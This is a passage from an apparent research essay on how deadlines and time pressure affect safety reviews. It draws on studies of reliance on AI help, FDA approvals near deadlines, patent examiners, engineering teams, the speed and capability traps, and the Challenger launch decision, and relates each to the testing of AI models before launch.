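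In an AI lab, the effect of a rushed meeting would then depend on what people expect beforehand. A team that has spent months preparing a launch, and has seen the last ten launches go ahead, probably leans towards release. Haste does little harm there if the model is safe, but it is dangerous in the rare case where the model is unsafe and the only person with the evidence is a tester who has ten minutes on the agenda. A team that presumes a model should stay unreleased until someone shows it is safe might make the opposite mistake under pressure and hold back a safe model.

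### Relying on AI help

People short of time can now also save effort by letting an AI system do part of the work. Safety teams do this too. For example, Anthropic's staff used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it. People who rely more on an AI may do better if it is usually right. The worry is over-reliance, which means accepting the AI's output when it is wrong.

In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied reliance on AI in a realistic task. They hired 40 experienced freelance developers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked, and gave half of them one hour and half four hours. Software recorded what the developers did, and an AI model then estimated how many steps an average person would have needed without AI help. The score is the fraction of those steps saved, so a developer who took 12 steps for work that would otherwise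 have needed 20 scored 0.4.

The one-hour group scored 0.45 on average, and the four-hour group scored 0.31. Developers with one hour also used the AI's output with little or no change in 26% of their interactions, compared with 12% for those with four hours, and rejected it less often. The groups did not differ significantly on simpler measures, such as the number of requests to the AI or the share of code it wrote, though the difference in the share of code was close to significant.

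Padmakumar and colleagues assumed from earlier research that time pressure increases reliance on AI, and used deadlines to test whether their new score could detect the increase. The result is therefore weaker evidence that time pressure has this effect, since it depends on an unfamiliar measure. The study also measured reliance but not the errors that came with it. Afterwards, the developers answered questions about how their own programs worked. Those who had relied more on AI gave slightly worse answers overall, but the relationship was very weak, and several heavy users understood their programs well.

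Two other recent experiments did record what happened when the AI was wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer), average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it.

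The experts switched from a correct judgment to a wrong one that matched the AI's as often with time pressure as without it, in 19 of 280 cases (about 7%) under each condition. Their errors were larger under pressure, missing the true percentage by an average of 28 points instead of 19, but with only 19 errors in each condition, that difference could easily be due to chance. Some of the switches may also have had nothing to do with the AI, since experts sometimes judge the same image differently two weeks apart.

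In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and could then change their own. They switched their answers in 17.7% of trials after a two-second view and 14.8% after a ten-second view. Much of this switching was sensible, because people who had seen the faces only briefly had made more mistakes to correct. The system improved accuracy most when people had only two seconds to look.

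When the system was wrong, participants' accuracy fell by 44% after the two-second view and 31% after the ten-second view, relative to their unaided answers. The difference between the two viewing times was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each, so the experiment could have missed a real effect. In a 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft, participants accepted or rejected an automated system's advice on which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. They caught fewer of the system's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25.

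How the AI presents its advice may matter as much as the deadline. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports mixed results overall, but hurried people over-relied on the AI more when its answer appeared before they had formed their own, a pattern not seen in people without time pressure. In the drift-diffusion example, an early answer from the AI would act like the lean towards "safe", and a hurried person would gather too little evidence to overcome it. A lab could easily ask testers to record their own reading of a result before they see a model's summary.

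More time alone might not be enough for people to catch an AI's errors. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake thought for longer but tended to defer to the AI more often when it was wrong. This was a trend rather than a firm result, and raising the stakes is different from extending a deadline. Still, people can use extra time to persuade themselves that the AI is right.

The evidence is therefore fairly consistent that hurried people rely more on AI, but mixed on whether they accept more of its errors. The difference matters less when the AI is accurate. In the pathology and face-matching experiments, AI help improved average performance and offset part of the decline caused by haste. But none of these experiments used an AI to help test itself.

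### When pressure does no harm or helps

Mäntylä and colleagues concluded that moderate pressure for limited periods could make people more efficient at well-structured, straightforward tasks. Running an established set of test questions on a new model probably fits that description, but interpreting a strange pattern of answers does not. Kuutila and colleagues cite a study in which a telecom company identified time pressure as the root cause of 70% of its algorithm defects but only 17% of its functionality defects. These figures rest on the company's own explanations of its errors, but they are consistent with the auditing result that time pressure harms complex work more.

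The Yerkes-Dodson law holds that people perform best under medium pressure and worse with less or more. Some company data fit this pattern. Bowrin and King tested it among auditors and found only that performance fell as pressure rose, with no sign that auditors did badly when pressure was low. People with an important task and a sense of responsibility may not need a deadline to stay alert. A lab that expects its safety staff to become careless without deadlines should check whether that happens.

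Time pressure can also improve judgment by making people ignore what doesn't matter. In one auditing experiment, it reduced the influence of irrelevant information. In a study by Lee and colleagues, people were less willing to continue a troubled software project when time pressure was high. The researchers regarded this as good because persisting can waste large sums on a failing plan. In an experiment by Fehrenbacher and Smith on choosing software to buy, people searched for information best when they were under time pressure and had to justify their choice in writing. In all three studies, people had too much information or were too attached to a plan, and a safety team may have either problem.

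The kind of pressure may also matter. Kuutila and colleagues report that teams did better when they found the pressure stimulating and believed that finishing on time was important, and worse when goals conflicted or the schedule seemed impossible. Safety staff might feel the first kind of pressure while building a safeguard they believe is urgently needed, and the second kind if the company insists on a thorough evaluation but allows too few days for it.

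In some fields, skill seems to protect people from time pressure. Chess grandmasters' play suffers less than weaker players' when time is short, and in one accounting experiment, knowledgeable participants improved under time pressure while the others got worse. Mäntylä and colleagues found no clear sign of a similar advantage among their students, possibly because few had much experience. Grandmasters have played thousands of games and seen how each ended, whereas an evaluator of a new AI model may be looking for a kind of failure nobody has seen before, and may never learn whether the previous model had one.

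## What happens to official reviews when deadlines or time allowances change

Drug regulators and patent examiners decide real cases under time limits, and researchers can check years later how those decisions turned out. Experiments on hurried people usually last a few hours at most, and little depends on the answers. The work of regulators and examiners is therefore the closest measured counterpart to approving an AI model, since they are experts judging a complicated product for an applicant who wants approval, under deadlines set by someone else.

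### Drug approvals just before a deadline

For two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. Congress then let the agency charge drug companies fees in return for faster decisions. The FDA had to complete 90% of its reviews within 12 months for standard drugs (10 months after 1997) and within six months for "priority" drugs, which filled a gap in treatment or improved significantly on existing products. If it missed this target, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars that paid for staff (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*).

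A study of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008 estimated, for each month of a review, the chance that the FDA would approve a drug still waiting. Under the six-month deadline for priority drugs, this chance was eight times as high in month six as in month four, and fell almost twelvefold by month eight. Priority drugs had no such peak before 1992. For standard drugs, the peak came in month 12 under the 12-month deadline and moved to month 10 when the deadline changed to 10 months. The deadlines clearly affected when the FDA approved drugs, but it is harder to show that they made its decisions worse.

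Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn had tried to show this in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or had a prominent "black box" warning added to its label. They reported such problems in 14% of the drugs the FDA approved close to a deadline and 3% of the others.

The FDA could not reproduce these numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director there, also objected that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter then admitted errors, including four or five missing black box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had "missed a whole bunch" of such warnings. He released his data, and the corrected figures were 15% of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline and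 5% of the 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

The finding still held after the correction, but it rests on few cases. The percentages correspond to 13 near-deadline drugs and 11 or 12 others, so missing four or five warnings was a large error. The corrected data also fit poorly with Throckmorton's objection, since only 28% of the drugs were in the near-deadline group. The two sides may have defined the deadline differently.

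In the 2012 study, Carpenter and his new coauthors analysed 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status, the company's experience and the number of earlier drugs for the same condition. Approval in the last two months before a deadline multiplied the odds of a new black box warning by 3.3 and the odds of a safety withdrawal by 6.9. The published standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 1.2 to 9 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals, so the size of both effects is very uncertain.

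FDA staff, including Clark Nardinelli, the agency economist who had written to the journal about the 2008 study, later did their own analysis. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) examined 219 drugs, of which 11 had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had received new black box warnings. The time between a drug's approval and the FDA's deadline did not predict either outcome, as Mezher (2017) reported in *FDA Officials*. With so few cases, this result does not rule out a moderate effect. The studies also cover many of the same drugs, so they are not independent tests.

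### Whether difficult drugs explain the pattern

Troublesome drugs may take longer to review. If the FDA approves the straightforward ones early, those still waiting near the deadline will be riskier on average, even if nobody rushes. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), a study of 222 treatments approved from 2001 to 2010, found that those approved near the deadline had later safety events at 1.9 times the rate of other treatments. But treatments reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the rest, which fits this explanation well. A fast review therefore does not seem harmful in itself, probably because the FDA can move quickly when a case is easy.

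Difficulty probably doesn't fully explain Carpenter's results, though. His comparison group included drugs that the FDA approved after missing the deadline, which presumably included some of the hardest cases. A supplementary analysis compared near-deadline drugs with drugs that had reached the same stage of review before deadlines existed, and gave similar results, so drugs that take ten or twelve months are not always this risky. However, the FDA also gained staff and money in 1992, and a reviewer can see warning signs in an application that researchers' datasets don't record. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledged that they could not eliminate such hidden differences.

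Carpenter and colleagues suspected that the harm from deadlines arose in the last stage of a review, when the FDA consults outside advisers and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of too little time for debate, and both they and the inspectors worried that the agency rushed to finish labels. Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs subject to deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee, though the evidence that drugs approved just before their deadlines were especially likely to miss this step was weaker. If this explanation is right, the FDA may often have been correct to approve the drug but wrong about the dose or the warnings.

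Schick and colleagues concluded instead that reviewers could not have detected the later problems from the data they had. If so, more time with the same data would not have helped. It is plausible but unproven that the deadlines made drugs less safe.

### December approvals

The FDA's review clock starts when a company submits its application, so official deadlines fall throughout the year. Yet *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) reports that 15% of US approvals between 1980 and 2016 came in December, almost twice the share expected from an even spread. In its data from the EU, the UK, Japan, China and South Korea, the figure was 21%. Approvals also bunched in the last ten days or so of each month, and they rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the US and the week before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries.

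No rule required approvals to bunch this way, and the FDA's reporting year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think that regulators like to finish pending work before a new period or a holiday. Outside the US, though, they dated some approvals by the drug's launch, so part of the bunching may reflect companies' plans.

Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reported adverse effects than other drugs approved for the same disease that year. With full controls, the difference was statistically significant in the EU but fell just short of significance in the US. The gap was also larger when December accounted for more of the year's approvals. In US data, a December share nine percentage points higher was associated with about 10% more reports per December drug.

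Reports of adverse effects are a crude measure, because doctors, patients and companies file them when they only suspect that a drug caused harm, and widely used drugs get more reports. The US pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for the size of each drug's market.

The difficulty explanation is less convincing for December than for official deadlines, since hard cases have no obvious reason to be ready at the end of the calendar year. Drugs approved in December had not spent unusually long under review, which suggests regulators were not putting off hard cases until then. They were also no more novel in their chemistry or in how they acted on the body. Companies did not seem to be timing risky applications to exploit a December rush, because US drugs submitted on dates that would put their official deadline in December had no more adverse effects than others.

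A regulator could also clear pending applications by rejecting them. Cohen and colleagues suggest that approvals are more attractive because the public can count them immediately, while any harm may take years to appear. A rejection quickly brings complaints from the company, and perhaps from patients.

Their estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year warrants caution. It assumes that rushing caused the whole December gap and that the drug caused every death reported as a suspected side effect. It also leaves out patients who benefited from earlier access. The researchers note that if regulators are usually too strict, laxer reviews could do more good than harm, although it would be odd to relax standards only in December.

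### Patent examiners with less time per application

The strongest causal evidence comes from the US Patent Office, which gives examiners fewer hours per application each time they move up a grade. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) followed about 9,000 examiners through their promotions, using more than a million applications. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners should not receive easier cases. The study also compared each examiner with themselves at earlier grades, which removes fixed differences between lenient and strict examiners.

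The hours in this table are for applications about artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields. The changes in the grant rate cover all fields and are in percentage points.

| Examiner's grade | Hours per AI application | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 | Rise after allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
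| GS-12 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14, may sign all decisions alone | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Examiners granted 68% of all applications in the sample, so a rise of 10 to 19 points is substantial. With less time, they also searched less for earlier inventions and were less likely to reject an application as obvious. An obviousness rejection takes a lot of work because the examiner often has to combine several older documents to show that a skilled person could have arrived at the invention. US law presumes an application is valid, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to refuse must grant the patent.

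Promotion changes more than the time allowance. At the top two steps, examiners also gain the right to sign decisions without a senior colleague's review. Less supervision could make them more lenient, but it cannot explain the 6.6 of the 10.3 points that came before those steps. Higher pay is an unlikely cause, because examiners also receive raises within a grade, and their grant rates tended to fall the longer they stayed there, then jump at the next promotion. This pattern also makes it unlikely that they grew more lenient with age. Promotion might still make people more confident or less careful for reasons unrelated to hours. The study cannot fully exclude this, since every promotion in the table also cut the time allowance.

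To judge whether the extra patents were weaker, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied to the European and Japanese patent offices, which use similar standards but spend more on each application. After US examiners were promoted to grades that allow less time per application, the patents they granted were less likely to be granted abroad. Foreign examiners make mistakes too, but there is no obvious reason they would disagree with a US examiner more often after that examiner's promotion.

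In later work, the pair found that US legal challenges also suggested more mistakes among the extra patents, according to a review on Jotwell, where law professors discuss recent scholarship. The pair estimated that more thorough examination would cost $660 million a year but save over $900 million in application and litigation costs.

### How far this applies to AI labs

The patent result suggests that the effect of too little time depends on the starting presumption for individual reviewers, as it does for hurried groups. If an AI lab releases a model unless its testers can show that it is dangerous, testers with less time will find fewer reasons to stop the release. Anthropic's process for Claude Opus 4.6 nominally started from the opposite presumption, but the company relied on staff opinion when the test scores were inconclusive. A minimum testing period would give testers more time,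 but it would not settle who has to prove that a model is safe or dangerous.

Labs choose their own launch dates, so the December approvals are a closer comparison than the FDA's official deadlines. But a regulator loses very little by waiting until January, while a lab that waits may lose customers or fall behind a rival, so the pressure to meet a launch date is probably stronger. A lab can also move that date without asking anyone, as OpenAI did when it abandoned the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra.

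A lab's reviewers work for the company that wants the approval, unlike the officials in these studies. This probably makes them more inclined to approve, although they also know the product better and their employer suffers if a launch goes badly. None of the studies can show the net effect of these influences.

Drug reviewers mostly read the results of trials that companies have already finished, often after five to ten years of work. AI evaluators usually have to produce and interpret the evidence in the same testing window, so a shorter window can leave them with less evidence as well as less time to think about it. Patent examiners also do their own searches, and they searched less when their hours fell. But AI labs also have a final stage similar to that of a drug review, when staff have to finish the system card, settle the safeguards and hear from outside testers as the launch date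 approaches.

Harm from rushed reviews would be much harder to detect at an AI lab than at the FDA. The corrected FDA data covered 314 drugs over 13 years and contained only about 25 severe safety problems. If AI models had the same rates, 12 rushed launches would lead to about two severe problems on average, and 12 unrushed launches to fewer than one. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, so a lab that has had no severe problem after a year of fast launches has learned little about whether its pace is safe.

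## Field studies of engineering and software teams working to deadlines

Like AI developers, design engineers have to judge the safety of what they themselves create, which makes them a closer comparison than regulators or patent examiners. In *Safety climate and increased risk*, Daniels, Beesley and colleagues followed 165 design engineers in 42 teams at three companies. Two of the companies designed offshore oil and gas platforms, mostly for the North Sea, and the third designed onshore plants such as pharmaceutical factories. A mistake in this work can kill someone years later, but many of the engineers had never worked offshore or on a building site, and they rarely met the people who would build or run what they designed.

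Studies of safety climate usually find fewer accidents where the climate is good. But most cover workers who could be hurt themselves or who see the people they might hurt, as nurses do. Daniels and colleagues asked whether a good climate still helps when the danger is remote and time is short.

### Shortcuts hour by hour

The researchers used experience sampling, which means asking people repeatedly what they are doing instead of asking them to recall it months later. Each engineer carried a handheld computer that sounded an alarm four times a day, Monday to Friday, in two to four separate weeks. The engineers answered 63% of the prompts on average, and the analysis covers 5,752 sets of answers. The method suits small decisions that people soon forget. It also allowed the researchers to compare each engineer's hours under a deadline with the same engineer's other hours, so a generally careless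 engineer could not distort the result.

At each alarm, the engineers said whether they were working to a strict deadline and whether it was imminent. They also said whether, in the past hour, they had:

- made assumptions about missing data
- reused an old design without updating it
- applied a solution that had worked well before
- added a feature that others would need to check.

Daniels and colleagues called these mental shortcuts "heuristics" and counted the yes answers. The count measures potential risk, not harm. A solution that worked before is often the safest choice, but it is risky to assume that it still fits.

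Before the sampling began, each engineer also rated the team's safety climate on a five-point scale. Engineers with an average view of the climate took about 50% more shortcuts when they had a deadline some way off than when they had none. The published coefficients imply that engineers who rated the climate a point higher than their teammates did took about twice as many shortcuts under such a deadline as with no deadline, while those who rated it a point lower took only about 10% more.

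Daniels and colleagues also concluded that, when there was no deadline, engineers who thought well of their team's climate took fewer shortcuts than others. This part of the result is much weaker. The coefficients imply a difference of perhaps 5%, which could easily be due to chance, and the researchers reported no separate test of it. The comparison is also between members of the same team, and an engineer who thinks better of the team than colleagues do may simply be more trusting.

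### The finished designs

For whole teams, Daniels and colleagues measured how complex the finished design was. Complex designs have more ways for parts to fail together, and simplifying them takes time. A co-author who was an experienced safety engineer rated the designs of 31 offshore teams without knowing the teams' climate scores or deadlines. The ratings included how novel each design was and how difficult it would be to install. A second engineer from outside the research group rated 19 of the designs, and the two engineers' ratings agreed closely.

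When deadlines were infrequent, teams with a climate one standard deviation above average produced designs about 0.7 points simpler on the seven-point scale than teams with an average climate. When deadlines were frequent, the teams with the better climate produced designs about 0.5 points more complex than the average teams did. Frequent deadlines are closer to a culture of urgency than a single deadline is, which makes this second result more relevant to an AI lab, but it is based on few teams. Deadlines were detectably linked to complexity only where the climate was at least 0.89 standard deviations above average. If climate scores followed a bell curve, about six of the 31 teams would meet that threshold.

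Difficult projects may also cause the pattern. A risky, complicated platform could bring more deadlines and make a team leader talk more about safety. Daniels and colleagues thought it unlikely that clients' requirements would raise both, and their results held when they adjusted for workload and team size. Project difficulty could explain some of the complex designs, but it would not explain why strong-climate teams with few deadlines had the simplest ones.

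### Trusting colleagues to catch the problem

Daniels and colleagues propose that people relax when they trust their teammates. In earlier experiments on "social compensation", people worked harder on a group task when they expected the others to do badly. In a team that takes safety seriously, the reverse may happen, with an engineer on a deadline assuming that somebody else will catch any problem and concentrating on finishing. For complex designs, the researchers instead point to group polarization, in which discussion among people who already agree makes their position more extreme. If most of a team takes shortcuts, its members will hear many arguments for taking them.

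The researchers did not measure either process. The engineers never said whether they were relying on a colleague, and the researchers did not record team discussions. Three of the five statements about climate concerned the team leader and only one concerned what teammates did for each other, so a leader who pushes hard for both safety and punctuality might produce the same scores. Engineers who rated the climate highly also reported imminent deadlines more often, which slightly supports this explanation.

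The timing doesn't clearly support the explanation either. If deadlines draw attention away from safety, imminent ones should do so most. But imminent deadlines had no detectable extra effect on shortcuts, whatever the engineer thought of the climate. A better test would look at the four shortcuts separately, but Daniels and colleagues published only the combined count. Trust in colleagues should mainly increase one shortcut, adding a feature for others to check, and have less effect on the reuse of old designs.

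Relying on good colleagues is also partly reasonable. If they catch the errors, a hurried engineer can leave some checks to them and save time with little harm. But this becomes dangerous when everyone does it at once, which is likely when a whole team has the same deadline.

An AI lab that prides itself on safety has the conditions for this. Its engineers rarely meet the people a model might harm, and it is often unclear whose check should have caught a problem. At Anthropic, for example, a tester could leave a doubtful result to the separate group that critiques the reports. A member of that group could assume the testers had already ruled out simple mistakes, and both could count on monitoring after release. Staff might also stay quiet, as Daniels and colleagues cite research in which workers were less likely to voice a safety concern if they thought their coworkers were competent to deal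 with it.

Platform designers had a further check because outside regulators had to approve their designs. AI labs mostly decide for themselves, so misplaced trust among colleagues could do more damage there. A good score on a staff survey of safety climate is poor evidence of how carefully people work in the week before a launch, though this does not mean that a lab would be safer if its staff rated its safety climate lower.

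### The speed trap

Daniels and colleagues took the engineers' deadlines as given, but companies also create deadlines themselves. In *The speed trap*, Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning (2002) drew on 19 months of observation inside an internet start-up. They argued that the need for speed can result from a company's own past emphasis on speed as well as from the market, the usual explanation, because fast decisions create a need for more fast decisions.

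The Harvard Gazette's *In business, silence is not golden* (2003) describes Leslie Perlow's 19 months at Versity.com, apparently the same company. Four University of Michigan students started it in 1999 to publish free lecture notes online and earn money from advertising. They raised $875,000 from investors and relatives, and within a few months they rented an office, recruited note takers at many universities and hired six more people. Venture capitalists then invested more, professional managers arrived, and the company moved to Silicon Valley. It bought a competitor, sold itself to another company, moved to San Diego, and filed for bankruptcy three months later.

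This history suggests how such a trap could work, although the links between the steps are an inference:

1. The founders hire quickly to get ahead of rivals, which commits them to paying salaries and rent every month.
2. They now have to grow before the money runs out, so they raise more from investors who expect faster growth.
3. To deliver it, they bring in managers and buy a competitor before they have settled their own disagreements about what the company is for.
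4. The unsettled questions return as larger problems, with more money at stake and less time to deal with them.

People at Versity.com had noticed many of the problems, but they told Perlow in private and not each other. They wanted to protect their working relationships, and speaking up threatened to slow the business down. The chief executive never fully voiced his concerns about the ethics of the core business. These reasons for staying quiet resemble the conflict explanation for the hurried seminary students, who seem to have walked on because someone was waiting for them. The case also suggests that silence can be part of the trap, because people can't resolve a disagreement that nobody raises.

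One failed company cannot show how common the trap is. Most internet start-ups of that period were in a hurry, the dot-com bubble burst during Perlow's study, and she thought it unlikely that silence alone had ruined the company. In *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, Eisenhardt (1989) studied eight microcomputer firms and found that the executives who decided fastest used more information than the slow ones. Shepherd (2020) describes the few studies of decision speed as conflicting, with some linking it to better performance and others to failure. Perhaps the executives in Eisenhardt's study could decide quickly because they already had good information, whereas the founders of Versity.com rushed because they had run out of time.

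The speed trap suggests that competition may not be the only reason AI labs hurry. A lab that releases a model every month leads its customers to expect monthly releases. If it raises money on a forecast of rapid growth, it commits to the launches that the forecast assumes. A lab could change some of this without its rivals' agreement, but it would have to disappoint people it has already made promises to.

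### The capability trap

Haste can also wear down a team's ability to do its work. Repenning and Sterman (2001) described this "capability trap" in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, after more than a dozen case studies in industries from cars to semiconductors. In their model, a team's output is the time it spends working multiplied by its capability, or how much it gets done per hour. Capability grows when people spend time on training, maintenance and better tools, and slowly decays when they don't. A team under pressure can cut that time and immediately produce more, because its capability takes a while to fall.

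In an invented example, a tester at an AI lab works 40 hours a week, spending 30 running tests and 10 improving the testing tools. The tester completes one test per hour of testing. This rate falls by 2% each week as the tools go out of date, and each hour of improvement raises it by 0.002 tests per hour. Ten hours of improvement offset the decline, so the tester completes 30 tests every week. The table shows what happens if the tester moves five hours from improvement to testing, or from testing to improvement.

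| Time since the change | 5 hours on improvement | 10 hours on improvement | 15 hours on improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 tests a week | 30.0 | 25.0 |
| 13 weeks | 31.0 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
| 26 weeks | 27.8 | 30.0 | 30.1 |
| 52 weeks | 23.6 | 30.0 | 33.1 |

The tester who cuts improvement work completes tests faster for about four months, then more slowly, and by week 37 has completed fewer in total than if nothing had changed. A manager who judged the change after one quarter would call it a success. Different numbers would change the timing, but the pattern is the one Repenning and Sterman call "better-before-worse".

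They also explain why managers often fail to notice the trap. If a manager wants each person to work six more hours a week, people find two hours by cutting breaks and web surfing, and quietly take the other four from training and improvement. The manager sees six hours' worth of extra output, concludes that people had been slacking, and overestimates the benefit of pressure by a factor of three. When output later falls, the manager's obvious response is to apply more pressure. One boss required a project manager to send hourly reports on a faulty prototype until it worked. The team soon solved the problem, which seemed to prove the boss right, although it had already been working around the clock and the reports took up some of its time.

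Under deadline pressure, engineers in all the organizations Repenning and Sterman studied kept serious design problems from their managers. Engineers at one company called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club", because each of them hid known defects in the hope that somebody else's would come out first. Companies also promoted people who rescued late projects, and those people then favoured others like themselves. A culture of urgency may outlast the emergency that started it, because the people in charge were promoted for handling emergencies.

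The evidence for the capability trap comes mainly from interviews, company records and simulations. Repenning and Sterman built the theory from the same cases that illustrate it, so those cases are not an independent test. Some of the companies escaped the trap, often by using the time that improvements saved to make further improvements.

The trap may be worse in safety testing than in a factory. Neglected machines eventually make fewer usable parts, and someone notices, but an AI lab that neglects its tests can still complete them all and publish a full report, even if the tests no longer detect what matters. For example, Anthropic's old hacking exercises could no longer be used to track progress by the time of Claude Opus 4.6. Repenning and Sterman also point out that improvements lose their value sooner where products and people change quickly, as they do at AI labs.

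Busy periods can lower standards even if the average workload never rises. Lyneis and Madnick (2009), in *Preventing Accidents and Building a Culture of Safety*, simulated an organization in which people skip safety procedures when work piles up and managers tighten enforcement when incidents increase. After a permanent 5% increase in work, enforcement brought the incident rate back to near its starting level. When the workload instead varied randomly around an unchanged average, the organization coped for over a year and then slowly deteriorated. In each busy spell, people skipped some procedures, so tasks took less time. The organization then planned its staffing around those shorter times and no longer had enough people to follow the procedures even in a normal month.

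This result depends on the model's assumptions, including how quickly staffing adjusts, and it shows only that such a decline is possible. An AI lab could check its own records for one. If the lab schedules its next evaluation based on how long the last one took, and that one was rushed, it may be making an emergency schedule normal.

### Schedule pressure in software projects

Data from software projects are more favourable to deadlines. Nan and Harter (2009), in *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time*, described pressure as having a U-shaped effect on delivery time and total effort, both of which were lowest under moderate pressure. According to Mountain Goat Software's *Time Pressure Improves Productivity & Quality*, a software trainer's blog post, Nan and Harter found that cutting a team's own estimate by up to 20% shortened delivery.

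Time pressure could still harm quality even if its effect on speed is U-shaped. *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development* (Nan, Harter and Thomas, 2003), an earlier version of the research, found no significant effect of time pressure on software quality, a more reassuring result than those of most laboratory experiments on hurried software work. But these measures describe each project separately, so they could miss the capability trap, in which one project finishes early to the detriment of a later one.

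*The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* presents a mathematical model of developers who care about quality but fear that missing a deadline will hurt their careers. In this model, adding slack to the schedule does not always preserve quality. A lab that gave its testers an extra week might likewise see little benefit if they still believed that finishing late would count against them.

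### Production pressure and injuries

Injuries are a more direct measure of harm than shortcuts or late deliveries. A company straining to meet a profit forecast might increase workloads or cut spending on safety training and maintenance, and more workers might get hurt as a result.

Even if injury rates were higher at such companies, that finding would be hard to apply to AI labs, because it would concern injuries to the companies' own employees. An AI company that takes risks to meet a financial target would mostly endanger its users and the public, whose injuries would not appear in its workplace records.

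In *Production Pressure, Cognitive Failures, and Injuries Under an Insecure Job Climate*, Lee, Tomas and colleagues (2023) surveyed 176 American workers in hazardous jobs, recruited online. Those who felt that their employer put production first reported more cognitive failures (everyday lapses of memory, attention and action), and people with more lapses reported more injuries. The link between pressure and lapses was stronger where colleagues worried about losing valued parts of their jobs, such as career prospects. Where such worries were high, a given increase in pressure was associated with about three times as many additional injuries through these lapses as where they were low.

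These figures are hard to trust. The workers reported an average of 5.8 different kinds of injury in the past year, from a list of 16, which is very high. Some may have agreed with almost every question, which alone would make pressure, lapses and injuries appear related. Lee and colleagues asked about injuries a month after the other questions, partly to reduce this kind of bias. But the injury question covered the whole past year, so most of the injuries could have happened before the first survey. Being injured might well have made workers distracted and resentful of their employer's priorities.

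Daniels and colleagues' study is stronger on this point because its engineers described only the past hour, and raters who did not know the teams' answers assessed the designs. Yet people may notice or admit their shortcuts more readily in some hours than in others. The deadlines were also not random, and managers may set strict ones for the kind of work that requires making assumptions and reusing old designs.

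An experiment can deal with this problem, and at least one has tested a norm of speed instead of a deadline. In research described by the Stockholm School of Economics, people who read a mission statement emphasizing speed were much more likely to choose an illegal option in hiring and firing decisions than people who read one emphasizing thoughtful care. The decisions did not involve engineering, and reading a statement is a weak substitute for working somewhere for years. But because the researchers chose who read which statement, the result is some evidence that a message about speed can itself change people's judgment.

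## Schedule pressure in the Challenger, Columbia and 737 MAX investigations

Official investigators can question managers under oath and read their emails, which researchers visiting a company usually cannot do. American investigators looked closely at schedule pressure after the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia and two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. Their reports describe in unusual detail how engineers raised doubts and how managers responded.

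### The night before the Challenger launch

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas leaked through. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found that NASA had been trying to fly more often than it could manage. Nine missions in 1985 had strained the agency, yet it scheduled 15 for 1986. Some contract staff at Kennedy Space Center worked 72 hours a week or more. NASA held Challenger's readiness review while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Inspectors finished examining that shuttle's boosters four days after the review and reported O-ring erosion.

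On the afternoon before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that built the boosters, learned that the temperature might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. On the coldest previous flight, a year earlier, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and more soot had blown past the first seal than on any other flight. In a teleconference at 8:45 p.m., Thiokol advised NASA not to launch below 53°F.

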